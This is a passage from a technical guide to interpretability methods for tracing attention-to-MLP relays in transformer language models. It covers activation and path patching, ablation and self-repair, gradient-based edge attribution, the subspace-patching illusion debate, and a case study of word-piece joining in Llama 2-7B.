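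In an invented example, the score is −2.5 for the singular prompt and +3.5 for the plural one, and the patch raises the singular prompt's score to +0.5. The total effect is 3.0 logits, half of the 6.0-logit gap between the prompts. Dividing the effect by this gap puts results from different prompt pairs on a common scale from 0 to 1, as *A Implies B* (2024) does in a study of logical reasoning.

To confine the patch to a subspace with projection P, the analyst replaces only the part of the write that lies inside it:

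```
h_patched = h_base + P (h_donor − h_base)
```

If patching only the part inside the subspace gives 2.7 of the 3.0 logits, and patching only the part outside it gives 0.2, the subspace carries nearly all of the effect. But a subspace patch can also succeed through a route the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) examines this illusion.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared a patch confined to a subspace with a full patch in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper studied heads that find the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. For patching these heads' attention patterns, queries and keys reduced to three dimensions worked as well as the full ones. This tested what determines where the heads attend, but the same comparison works for what a head writes.

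### Ablation as the test of necessity

Putting the write from the plural run into the singular run tests whether the write is sufficient to shift the answer. To test whether it is necessary, the analyst removes or replaces it in the plural run and measures how far the score falls.

The two tests can disagree. If two heads both bring the number to "table" and either is enough, supplying one write changes the answer but removing one has no effect. If the answer depends on both writes, removing either breaks it but supplying one alone does nothing. A small drop after ablation can also result from self-repair, in which later components make up for what is missing.

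An analyst can replace the write with zeros, with its average over many texts, or with its value from the other prompt. Zeros also remove the part of the write that is the same at every token, and can give later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how much the choice of replacement matters. Given the prompt "The organization estimates that", followed by a number and a hyphen, GPT-2 small assigned an 88.1% probability to continuing with another number. This fell to 82.5% when the researchers corrupted the input to head 5.6 with random noise, but only to 88.0% when they patched the head with its activation for a different number.

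This head may help the model recognise that a number precedes the hyphen. Noise disrupts that information, but a patch from a prompt with a different number preserves it. The noise result would therefore mislead an analyst who wants to know which number the head carries. Replacing what the head writes with its value from a matched prompt is a better test of whether particular information is necessary.

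### Holding the later MLPs fixed

In the last step, the analyst records the output of every later MLP in the base run, then repeats the patched run with those MLPs frozen at their recorded outputs. The later MLPs include the one in the head's own layer unless the model uses parallel blocks. If the model produces its answer at a position after the destination, the analyst should also freeze the MLPs at that position or report that they were left free.

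Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the patch raises the score by 3.0 logits when the MLPs are free and by 1.2 logits when they are frozen.

```
direct effect          = 1.2
MLP-mediated effect    = 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8    (60% of the total)
total / direct         = 3.0 / 1.2 = 2.5
```

If the total were 0.9 instead, the MLP-mediated effect would be −0.3 and the ratio 0.75, so the MLPs would oppose the write's effect on the output. The ratio is unreliable when the direct effect is small. For example, a total of 0.5 and a direct effect of 0.05 give a ratio of 10, although the path moves the score by only half a logit. Reporting both effects in logits is better.

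The ratio doesn't measure gain along the written direction either. Suppose a head writes 0.6 units of r, which directly raises the answer's logit by 0.3. In response, an MLP writes −0.2 units of r, which lowers the logit by 0.1, and one unit of another direction, which raises it by 0.8. The total effect is 1.0 logit and the ratio is 3.3, but the gain along r is −0.33. The MLP damps the write along r and converts it into another direction that raises the answer's logit more.

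Freezing the MLPs also removes anything that later heads would have read from them. To see how much this matters, the analyst can freeze the later heads' outputs as well. With invented numbers again:

| Later heads | Later MLPs | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| frozen | frozen | 0.5 |
| free | frozen | 1.2 |
| frozen | free | 1.6 |
| free | free | 3.0 |

Freeing the heads alone adds 0.7 logits, and freeing the MLPs alone adds 1.1. Freeing both adds 0.7 more than the sum of the two, for instance because a later head copies what an MLP wrote or an MLP responds to a later head. The MLP-mediated 1.8 includes this extra 0.7, although the MLPs do not produce it on their own.

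Some researchers use "direct effect" only for what the write itself adds to the logits, which is the 0.5 in the first row. Lieberum and colleagues measured this narrower quantity in Chinchilla and found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the positive direct effect. The components' total effects were only loosely correlated with their direct effects. Head 18 in layer 24 had an unusually large total effect, mainly through the later heads that pick the answer's letter. A total effect far above the narrow direct effect is therefore not evidence of an MLP stage. Showing that the effect depends on the MLPs requires a run with the MLPs frozen and the later heads free.

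Freezing one MLP at a time helps locate the effect, but the separate effects may not sum to the total. If one MLP responds to the head's write and a second responds to the first MLP's output, freezing either could remove 1.5 of the 1.8 logits. The two results would then sum to 3.0, more than the MLPs contribute together.

### Path patching

Activation patching changes a write for every later component at once. Path patching changes it for only one of them. To follow a head's write into a particular MLP, the analyst

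1. records the MLP's input x and the head's write h_base in the base run, and the head's write h_donor in the donor run;
2. recomputes the MLP's output with x − h_base + h_donor as its input, before normalisation;
3. runs the base prompt again with this new MLP output in place of the old one, and measures the change in the score.

Only this MLP receives the donor write, so the change in the score measures the write's effect through the direct connection from the head to the MLP. The analyst can let later components respond to the MLP's changed output, or freeze them to isolate the direct path from the MLP to the logits.

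Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalise the method to any set of paths. They copy shared parts of the computation until every path has its own input. Let f₀ be a head and f₁ a later MLP in a simplified network. The output f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x then becomes

```
f₁( f₀(x₃) + x₂ ) + f₀(x₁) + x₀
```

If all four copies of x are the same, this is the original network. Changing only x₃ to the donor input tests the route from the head through the MLP, and changing only x₁ tests the head's direct route. If only x₃ matters, the head's write affects the output entirely through the MLP. If both matter, the MLP strengthens or weakens an effect the head would have had anyway. Heimersheim and Nanda call these cases mediation and "amplification/calibration", and note that ordinary patching can't distinguish them. Their "amplification" refers to the effect on the output, so it includes conversion.

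The same construction can test whether a list of paths is enough to explain a behaviour. The analyst gives the donor input to every path not on the list and measures how much the output changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this with the change when they treat no path as important:

```
proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the listed paths kept) / (average change with no path kept)
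```

One test examined induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. The standard account, in which a previous-token head determines where an induction head attends, explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the loss. Adding paths for longer repeated phrases and for a tendency to repeat earlier words raised this to 73.5%. A relay from an attention head to an MLP could likewise be real but explain only a small part of a behaviour.

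The average must use absolute changes, because otherwise a patch that raises the score by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest would seem to have no effect. A high proportion explained shows only that the listed paths are sufficient. If any three of five heads are enough to produce the answer, a list with only three of them explains the whole effect, and the analyst might miss the other two.

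### The dose test

Patching a whole write gives one point on a response curve. To find out whether an MLP responds disproportionately, the analyst scales the write from zero upwards. With h̄ for the head's average write, the scaled write is

```
h(α) = h − (1 − α) P (h − h̄)
```

At α = 0 the head writes none of its usual variation in the subspace, and at α = 1 it writes what it normally does. The neuron in the earlier "keys" example illustrates a bend. It had an input weight of 3 along r, received −1 from the rest of the vector and added 2 logits per unit of output. The head wrote 0.6 units of r, and for simplicity we assume its average write is zero.

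| Scale α | Direct effect | Effect through the neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.60 | 1.90 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 3.40 | 3.85 |

The direct effect grows linearly with α. The neuron contributes nothing until α reaches about 0.56, then adds 0.9 logits for each further increase of 0.25. If the curve flattens instead, the response is saturating.

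Scaling the MLP's output can't reveal the threshold, because the threshold lies between the MLP's input and its output. Apart from the effect of the final normalisation, scaling the output scales its direct contribution to the logits by the same factor, so any other nonlinearity must come from later components. At α = 1, halving the neuron's output halves its contribution from 1.6 logits to 0.8, while halving the attention head's write removes the contribution.

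The final score can also curve for reasons unrelated to the MLP under test. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the curvature of the output score as a neuron's input changes with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The score's curvature was 2 to 66 times greater across three model families, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. To attribute curvature to one MLP, the analyst should therefore plot that MLP's own response along a chosen direction, with the normaliser's divisor held at its original value.

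Plotting each prompt separately also helps. If the threshold dose differs between prompts, the average curve can look nearly straight even though every individual curve bends sharply. Doses well above 1 may produce writes larger than any the head makes on real text, so a bend that appears only at those doses is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

### Searching many connections with gradients

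GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or edges, between its heads, MLPs, input and output. Patching each one separately on many prompts is slow, and the number is far higher in large models. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates the effect of every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

```
EAP(u → v) = (z_u′ − z_u) · ∂L(s)/∂v
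```

Here z_u is u's write on the original prompt s, z_u′ is its write on the altered prompt, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss L changes with v's input. To study a logit difference, the analyst uses its negative as the loss. The score estimates how much L would change if only v received the altered write and everything after v were recomputed, so it approximates path patching along the edge from u to v.

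The estimate assumes the response is linear. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) notes that the estimate fails completely when the measure is KL divergence from the unpatched output. That divergence is at its minimum of zero before the intervention, so its gradients are all zero. An inactive ReLU neuron causes a similar failure.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduce the problem with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m blends of the two prompts' token embeddings, e for the original and e′ for the altered prompt:

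```
EAP-IG(u → v) = (z_u′ − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_(k=1…m) ∂L( e′ + (k/m)(e − e′) ) / ∂v
```

They found that m = 5 was enough in practice. For the neuron in the dose table, averaging reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Removing the write lowers this neuron's contribution by 1.6 logits. EAP estimates 3.6 if the gradient is taken where the neuron is on, and 0 if it is taken where the write is absent and the neuron is off. If the write grows in step with the blend, the neuron is on at three of the five points and EAP-IG estimates 2.16, which is much closer but still 35% too high. So gradient estimates are least reliable for relays where a small write pushes neurons past a threshold.

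Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact patching scores on six tasks in GPT-2 small, higher than EAP scores on every task. They then tested whether the highest-scoring edges could reproduce the behaviour with all other edges patched. For subject–verb agreement, the edges chosen by EAP failed entirely until 1,000 were included, but EAP-IG's did not. For indirect object identification, edges chosen by exact patching soon recovered over 80% of the model's performance, but both gradient methods levelled off at about 60%. A method's scores can therefore correlate well with exact patching over all edges and still be wrong for the few edges that matter.

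Later benchmarks support using EAP-IG for a first search. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models up to Llama 3.1 8B. It scored how well the parts of the model that each method selected reproduced the model's behaviour, across many selection sizes. Attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to keep did best. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs has the best average score on this benchmark. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, recommends EAP-IG as its default.

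*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that gradient scores also vary strongly between inputs. A ranking from a few prompts may therefore not hold for others. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well in a competition built on the benchmark. However, these benchmarks score whole sets of components, so a method could do well on them and still misjudge the edge from one head to one MLP.

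Zhang and Wang offer a way to decide which scores to distrust. For a patch δ with a first-order estimate Δ̂, they compute

```
reliability score = |δᵀ H δ| / (2 |Δ̂|)
```

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. Values well below 1 suggest that the estimate is accurate, and near 1 the error may be as large as the estimate. They correct the flagged components with the same second-order term, and on Llama-3.1-8B a version with five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. The score uses derivatives at the starting point, so it may still miss a neuron that starts far below its threshold.

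The analyst should use exact patching for every edge named in the final claim, and whenever the claim depends on an effect's size or sign. It is also worth patching a few low-scoring edges into MLPs that should respond, judging by the weights, because a gradient near zero can hide a real effect. The effect of changing several edges together can't be inferred from their separate scores, so the analyst also has to patch the whole proposed path.

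### Controls

The first control replaces the patch with random vectors of the same length, at the same position and preferably within the head's own write subspace. The analyst measures their effects both with the MLPs free to respond and with them frozen, then checks where the real patch falls among, say, 100 random ones. The comparison should use effects in logits rather than the ratio of total to direct effect, because a random vector often has almost no direct effect, so its ratio means little.

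Patching the other heads in the layer in the same way shows whether the effect is specific to the chosen head. If most of them move the score by about as much, the claim should be about the group. Some heads write longer vectors than others, so the comparison is worth repeating with every patch scaled to the same length.

The same head should have less effect at positions where the proposed relay doesn't operate, such as "on" in "The keys on the table". Patching at the first "The" checks the code. Both prompts are identical up to that point and the model can't attend to later tokens, so if patching there changes anything, the experiment has a bug.

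Held-out prompts test whether the result extends beyond the examples used to find the path. Lieberum and colleagues replaced the answer labels A to D in Chinchilla's prompts with random capital letters. The three-dimensional patch, which had matched the full patch on ordinary questions, then recovered only a third to a half of the loss. Removing the introductory sentence or changing the separators between answers made no significant difference. The subspace thus carried both general information about the order of the answers and information specific to the letters A to D.

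Freezing attention patterns separates a write's effect on where later heads attend (the QK route) from its effect on what they carry (the OV route). The analyst records all later attention weights in the base run, then repeats the patched run using those weights. If the effect survives, the QK route is unimportant. The effect would disappear for the inhibition heads in the indirect-object task, because they work by changing where a mover head attends.

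In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) ran this control on vectors added to the residual stream to make three models refuse or comply with requests. Freezing all attention weights weakened the added vectors' effect by 8.83% on average, while freezing the heads' value vectors weakened it by 64%. Subtracting the added vector from the MLPs' inputs weakened it by 45.17%. These percentages add up to more than 100 because the routes overlap, so they aren't each route's share of the effect. An analyst testing a relay can run the same comparison on a head's write. The analyst can also freeze that head's own attention in a separate run to check whether its write changed because of what it copied or where it attended.

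## How the interventions can mislead

An intervention can change a model's answer through a path the model doesn't normally use, or barely change the answer even though the path being tested matters. Running more prompts often doesn't reveal either error.

### A subspace patch can open an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a search of an MLP's hidden activations (its neurons' outputs before W_out) can find a direction that changes the answer when patched, even if the MLP contributes almost nothing. Finding such a direction is therefore not enough to show that the MLP passes on what an earlier head wrote.

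Let a be the activations in the donor run, b those in the base run, and v a direction of length 1. Patching along v turns b into b + ⟨v, a − b⟩ v. This can only change the answer if a and b differ along v and if moving along v affects the output. But different parts of v can meet these two conditions. Let d be a direction along which the prompts differ but which W_out maps to zero. Let e be a dormant direction, at right angles to d, which would affect the output but has the same value in both runs. Patching d alone does nothing because W_out discards it, and patching e alone does nothing because there is no difference to copy. For v = (d + e)/√2, however, the patch becomes

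```
b_patched = b + ½ ⟨d, a − b⟩ (d + e)
```

The patch takes the difference along d and adds half of it along e. W_out discards the component along d, but the component along e changes the output.

A toy network from the paper shows the effect. It copies a number x to its output through three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes the output as twice the second value plus the third, so normally only the third value carries x to the output. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives hidden values of (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5. This matches the output for x = 5, even though the patch leaves the third value unchanged.

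Real MLPs can have many such directions. In GPT-2 small, W_out maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so it discards at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object task, where inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether later mover heads should avoid the first or the second name. MLP 8 lies between the two groups, but earlier work had found no significant contribution from it. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that has the desired effect when patched. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name, which averaged about 3.5 before patching. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

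| What they patched | MLP 8, hidden activations | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its unreadable part | 0% | 13.9% |
| All activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

A direction in the MLP's activations is "readable" if W_out doesn't discard it. A direction in the residual stream is readable if the query matrices of the three main mover heads can read it. The second definition is only an approximation because other heads read the stream too.

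Removing the unreadable part of the trained direction in MLP 8 eliminated most of the direction's effect, although patching that part alone did nothing. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal. It also had a larger effect than patching the whole stream, so a direction that beats the full patch isn't necessarily illusory. A more informative check is to remove the unreadable part, rescale the rest to length 1 and patch again.

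The direction in MLP 8 worked on new names, objects and sentence templates, so testing on held-out prompts doesn't expose this failure. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Repeating the search with random weights is a useful control, since a direction found this way can't reflect anything the MLP learned.

The same problem can arise when an analyst trains a direction for patching a head's write. One part of the direction may vary between prompts without affecting the MLP, while another part strongly affects the MLP but lies outside the head's write subspace. The patch would then add something the head can't write. Restricting the search to the write subspace prevents this, but the analyst should still check that the head's writes normally vary along the part of the direction that the MLP reads.

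### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check can reject a good explanation. In the toy network, both sides agree that the third hidden value is the real carrier of the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a readable part (0, 0.4, 0.2) and an unreadable part (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with the readable part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so by this check the real carrier would count as an illusion.

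However, this result depends on leaving the readable part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues claim in a footnote that rescaling makes the result worse, but the patch formula gives an output of exactly 5 when that part is rescaled to length 1. The real carrier then passes the check, but so does the illusory direction, because a network with one output reads only one direction, and the readable part of any other direction must lie along it. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check works.

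The objection is weaker for MLP 8, where W_out reads 768 dimensions. According to the same footnote, Makelov and colleagues' code did rescale the parts, so a shorter vector doesn't fully explain the fall from 46.7% to 13.5%.

Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the direction in MLP 8 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. A percentage reduction in logit difference can exaggerate an effect. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. In the indirect-object test, though, a 46.7% reduction in a logit difference of 3.5 is about 1.6 logits, a substantial shift for one component even if it rarely changes the answer.

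Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues studied factual recall by training a separate direction for each pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. Such a direction may fit only that pair, so its success is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts in general.

The two sides agree on some of the evidence but disagree about what to call a patch that works in MLP 8. When Wu and colleagues repeated the indirect-object search, patching the residual stream changed the answer as intended in 70% of cases, but patching MLP 8 did so in only 4%, and they concluded that the MLP carries hardly any of the signal. They still consider a patch that works there a discovery about how the network represents information. Makelov and colleagues concede that MLP 8 could contain two real signals that normally cancel, but think this unlikely. They also concede that their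 distinction assumes that components such as MLPs are meaningful units. A relay claim is about what the MLP does in an ordinary run, so a direction that fails the check is poor evidence for such a claim under either interpretation.

### Patched activations the model never produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats the illusion as one case of a wider problem. In its experiments, three common types of intervention, including DAS, moved activations further from their natural distribution than the baseline variation within it. Whether this matters depends on the claim being made. A change is usually harmless if no later computation responds to it, but one that activates normally silent neurons can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

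In one of their constructed examples, a small network sorts inputs into classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B input makes the network classify it as A, but by activating a neuron that is inactive for every natural input of either class. In an extended version, adding the same difference produces A in one context and a third class, C, in another context that would not normally lead to C.

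For a patch into an MLP, the analyst can list the neurons that are active in the patched run but inactive in both the base and donor runs. If these neurons produce most of the effect, the patch probably doesn't show how the model normally works. Testing the patch in several contexts can reveal changes that one context hides. Grant and colleagues also trained DAS to keep patched activations closer to natural ones, and could do so without losing accuracy. They warn that this reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of activating unused paths.

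### Self-repair after ablation

Ablation has the opposite problem, because self-repair can hide a path that matters. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 1,209 factual prompts to test a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They replaced the outputs of attention layers with outputs from other prompts and measured how much later layers changed their contributions to the top answer's logit. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

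Part of the recovery came from later attention layers that contributed more. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLPs' share grew with the depth of the ablated layer, and they accounted for almost all of the recovery when that was layer 23 of 32.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same phenomenon for single heads on general text. Their measure is

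```
self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect
```

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

The final normalisation produces some of this recovery, without any response from later heads or MLPs. Removing a write often shortens the final residual vector, so the normaliser divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the right token's logit is 15 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head makes the other contributions grow by 2%, they add about 0.3, which offsets most of the loss. By a rough measure, normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. Rushing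 and Nanda tested one last-layer head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The divisor fell in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's write with one from other text, and in every case when they replaced it with zeros.

Other recovery comes from particular components. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines what happens in GPT-2 small after removing three mover heads. Two later heads that normally oppose the movers accounted for 39% of the self-repair, while other heads, called backup heads, recovered the answer by a different mechanism. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a mover head may also write a signal that the name has been copied, and that backup heads act when this signal is missing. They support this with the finding that backup heads started copying names when given the residual stream that the mover heads normally read.

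### Damping can look like repair

An MLP that damps everything it reads will also appear to repair an ablated head. Consider two invented cases, with contributions in logits:

| Case | Head | Later MLP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damping, head intact | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Damping, head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, head intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup, head removed | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Removing the head lowers the total by 0.3 in both cases, and the measured self-repair is 0.7 in both. In the damping case, the head's write adds only 0.3 logits to the intact model's answer, so ablation correctly measures its net effect. In the backup case, the head supplies the whole logit, so ablation understates its contribution.

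Gain can't distinguish the two cases either. If these numbers measured writing along the head's direction, the MLP's gain would be −0.7 in both, but its co-writing would be 0 with damping and 0.7 with a backup. An analyst therefore needs the MLP's output with and without the write, not just the difference between them.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan's figures for Llama-3.2-1B imply that removing the previous layer's write changes the MLP's output along that write's direction from −0.222 to +0.275 of the write's length. The positive output doesn't prove that the MLP has a backup function, because ordinary co-writing, in which both layers write in the same direction, remains when the MLP stops damping the removed write.

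Scaling the write down gradually can help distinguish simple damping, which gives a nearly straight response, from a backup that switches on below some threshold, which gives a bend. Patrawala and colleagues saw nearly straight responses when they scaled whole-layer writes, which suggests general damping more than a switched backup. They left open whether the compensation they saw when the write was scaled to zero came from a separate self-repair mechanism, and warned that such extreme scaling produces states the model doesn't normally reach.

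The opposition between neighbouring layers also depends on the token and its position. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted an average of 12.4 clearly opposed pairs of neighbouring layers at newline tokens and 7.6 at the word "sustainability". The count rose by about one for every thousand tokens of preceding text. Ablation effects are therefore easier to compare between similar tokens at similar positions.

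Holding the normaliser's divisor constant and replacing activations with those from a matched prompt, rather than with zeros, limits these problems. Self-repair is usually incomplete, so removing an important head should still have some effect, but a small effect doesn't prove that a head is unimportant.

### Patching one write into the wrong context

If the analyst corrupts the whole prompt and restores only the head's write, any local information the write depends on is missing. The write may then have no effect, as with "Nobel" when "Peace" is absent, or its effect may change sign.

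Suppose a SwiGLU neuron raises the right answer by 1 logit per unit of output. In the original run, the head gives the neuron a linear input of 1 and the local token gives it a gate input of 2, so the neuron adds 1.76 logits. In the corrupted run, the linear input is 0 and the gate input is −1.28. Restoring only the head's write in the corrupted run makes the neuron contribute −0.28 logits. The head then seems to suppress the answer, although it supports that answer in the original run.

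Restoring only the gate input would have no effect because the linear input would still be 0, but restoring both would add 1.76 logits. The analyst should therefore restore the write and the local information separately and together. Removing the write from the original run, where everything else is intact, also helps. If this lowers the right answer's logit, the negative result in the corrupted run wasn't evidence of suppression. The analyst should run this check before interpreting negative effects in middle layers, such as those in a language-switching circuit, as suppression.

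### What logit-lens scores and probes leave out

A logit-lens score counts only a write's direct contribution, so it can attribute nearly all of a relay's effect to the MLP and almost none to the head, even if the MLP's contribution depends entirely on the head. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the last layers acted almost only directly. Ranking components by logit-lens score therefore favours late layers.

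The score can also be too high. In most layers and prompts, it was larger than the effect of ablation, because later components compensated for the loss.

Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations, have a different limitation. They can show that a head's write contains grammatical number, but not that the MLP uses it. In MLP 8 of GPT-2 small, the unreadable part of the trained direction separated the two name orders better than the readable part did, so a probe could use it. But patching that part had no effect, because W_out discards it.

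Wu and colleagues make the same point about neurons. They cite work on GPT-2 XL in which activations that correlated strongly with a concept had little or no effect on predictions. To test whether an MLP uses the direction a probe found, the analyst can remove that direction from that MLP's input alone and check whether the output changes more than it does when random directions are removed.

### Symptoms and checks

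| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| A trained direction inside an MLP changes the answer, but patching the whole MLP does not | The patch opens an unused path | Remove the part W_out discards, rescale the rest and patch again |
| A patch activates neurons that are silent in both original runs | The patched activations are unlike any the model produces | Measure how much of the effect those neurons cause, and repeat in other contexts |
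| Removing a head costs less than its direct effect | Damping, a backup or normalisation | Fix the divisor, then compare later outputs with and without the write |
| Restoring one write lowers the right answer's logit | The corrupted run lacks information the write needs | Restore that information too, and remove the write from the original run |
| Only late components have high logit-lens scores | Earlier writes act through later components | Patch the earlier writes with later MLPs free and frozen |
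| A probe succeeds, but patching its direction does nothing | Later components do not use that direction | Remove it from the MLP's input alone and compare with random directions |

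## A worked analysis: joining word pieces in Llama 2

Tokenizers keep common words whole and split rarer ones into pieces. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian". In a decoder-only model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the position of the last piece is the first that can represent the whole word. Researchers call the process of building that representation detokenization. It is a good place to look for a relay, because only attention can move information about the first piece to the last piece's position, where an MLP can then respond to both.

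In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced how Llama 2-7B joins word pieces. They conclude that most of this happens in layer 1, the second of the model's 32 layers, counting from 0. On their account, attention writes a signal about the earlier piece at the last position, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there.

### A score for whether the model recognised the word

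Busigin and Pinter took English words that the tokenizer keeps whole and forced them into pieces. They ran the model on both versions of each word and compared the residual vectors at the last position in layer 30. They call the cosine between these two vectors canonicity. "Shown" split as "sh|own" scores 0.96, while "show|n", which looks more natural to a person, scores only 0.29. After "sh|own", the model's top next token is "in", the same as after the whole word. After "show|n", it is "ights", as if the "n" had started the word "nights".

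Across all splits, canonicity predicts how closely the model's behaviour on the split word matches its behaviour on the whole word. Its rank correlation with the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions (zero when they are identical) is −0.86. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the top next token is the same as for the whole word in 78% of cases, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. Busigin and Pinter chose layer 30, the second-to-last, because the correlations were strongest there, which slightly overstates them. But the second-to-last layer was also best, or nearly best, in eleven other models, so the choice doesn't look tuned to Llama 2.

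The score only works for words that have their own token. Rare words and names, which tokenizers split in ordinary use, have no whole-word vector to compare with. A low score could also mean that the model represents the word in a different but usable way. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge both limits.

### Pairs that share one piece

The patching experiments use 12,663 pairs of two-piece splits. In each pair, one split succeeds and the other fails, and their canonicities differ by at least 0.30. Each input contains only a start-of-text marker and the two pieces.

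In 6,409 of the pairs, the two splits share their last piece, as "po|or" (successful) and "err|or" (failed) do. The embedding at the last position is then the same in both runs, so any difference there must have come through attention. In the other 6,254 pairs, the splits share their first piece, as in the invented example "po|or" and "po|et". Attention then brings nearly the same signal in both runs, and a component makes a difference only if it responds to the last piece.

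Busigin and Pinter patched one component's output at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. They scored the result by its similarity to the successful word, with the unpatched failed split at 0% and the successful one at 100%. A patch from "po|or" therefore works if it makes the model treat "err|or" as "poor". The experiment shows where a word's identity enters the last position, but not why "err|or" failed to become "error".

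With the last piece shared, patching layer 1's attention output closed 53% of the gap. With the first piece shared, the same patch closed 1%, while patching layer 1's MLP output closed about 53%. To check that these patches also changed predictions, Busigin and Pinter compared them with patches from an unrelated word.

| Measure | Failed split | Patch from unrelated word | Patch from successful split | Successful split |
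|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention patch, last piece shared: similarity | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Attention patch, last piece shared: same top token | 3.5% | 3.9% | 27.6% | 60.4% |
| MLP patch, first piece shared: similarity | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| MLP patch, first piece shared: same top token | 1.9% | 2.9% | 26.8% | 64.0% |

Each 53% figure refers to a different gap, so the two aren't shares of one effect. When two splits share a first piece, their attention outputs already have an average cosine of 0.948, so swapping them changes very little. The 1% figure therefore confirms that the design holds attention's contribution nearly constant, but it isn't evidence that attention is unimportant for those words.

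Early attention also carries information between separate words, so the effect might have nothing to do with joining pieces. Busigin and Pinter tested this with 1,000 two-word sequences, paired like "the cat" and "a cat". Because these sequences have no whole-word vector, Busigin and Pinter measured similarity to the donor run's layer 30 vector. The attention patch closed 6.2% of the gap for separate words, compared with 50.8% for words split into pieces.

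### What the three heads write

Three of layer 1's heads (24, 27 and 28) together close 39% of the gap in the pairs with a shared last piece, and head 27 alone closes 17%. The effect comes through their value vectors, so it depends more on what the heads copy than on how strongly they attend. For words with different first pieces, the whole attention layer's outputs have an average cosine of 0.739, but the outputs of these three heads have cosines of only 0.14 to 0.23. So most of what the layer writes is common to all words, while what these heads write varies with the piece.

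The heads are unlikely to be writing a faint copy of the whole word's embedding for the MLP to strengthen, because their writes overlap very little with that embedding. The mean cosine between the two is 0.053. In Llama 2-7B's 4,096 dimensions, the cosines between random vectors spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A single cosine of 0.053 would be 3.4 standard deviations from zero, and an average this high over thousands of pairs is not a random fluctuation. But a component of this size along the embedding accounts for only 0.3% of a write's squared length.

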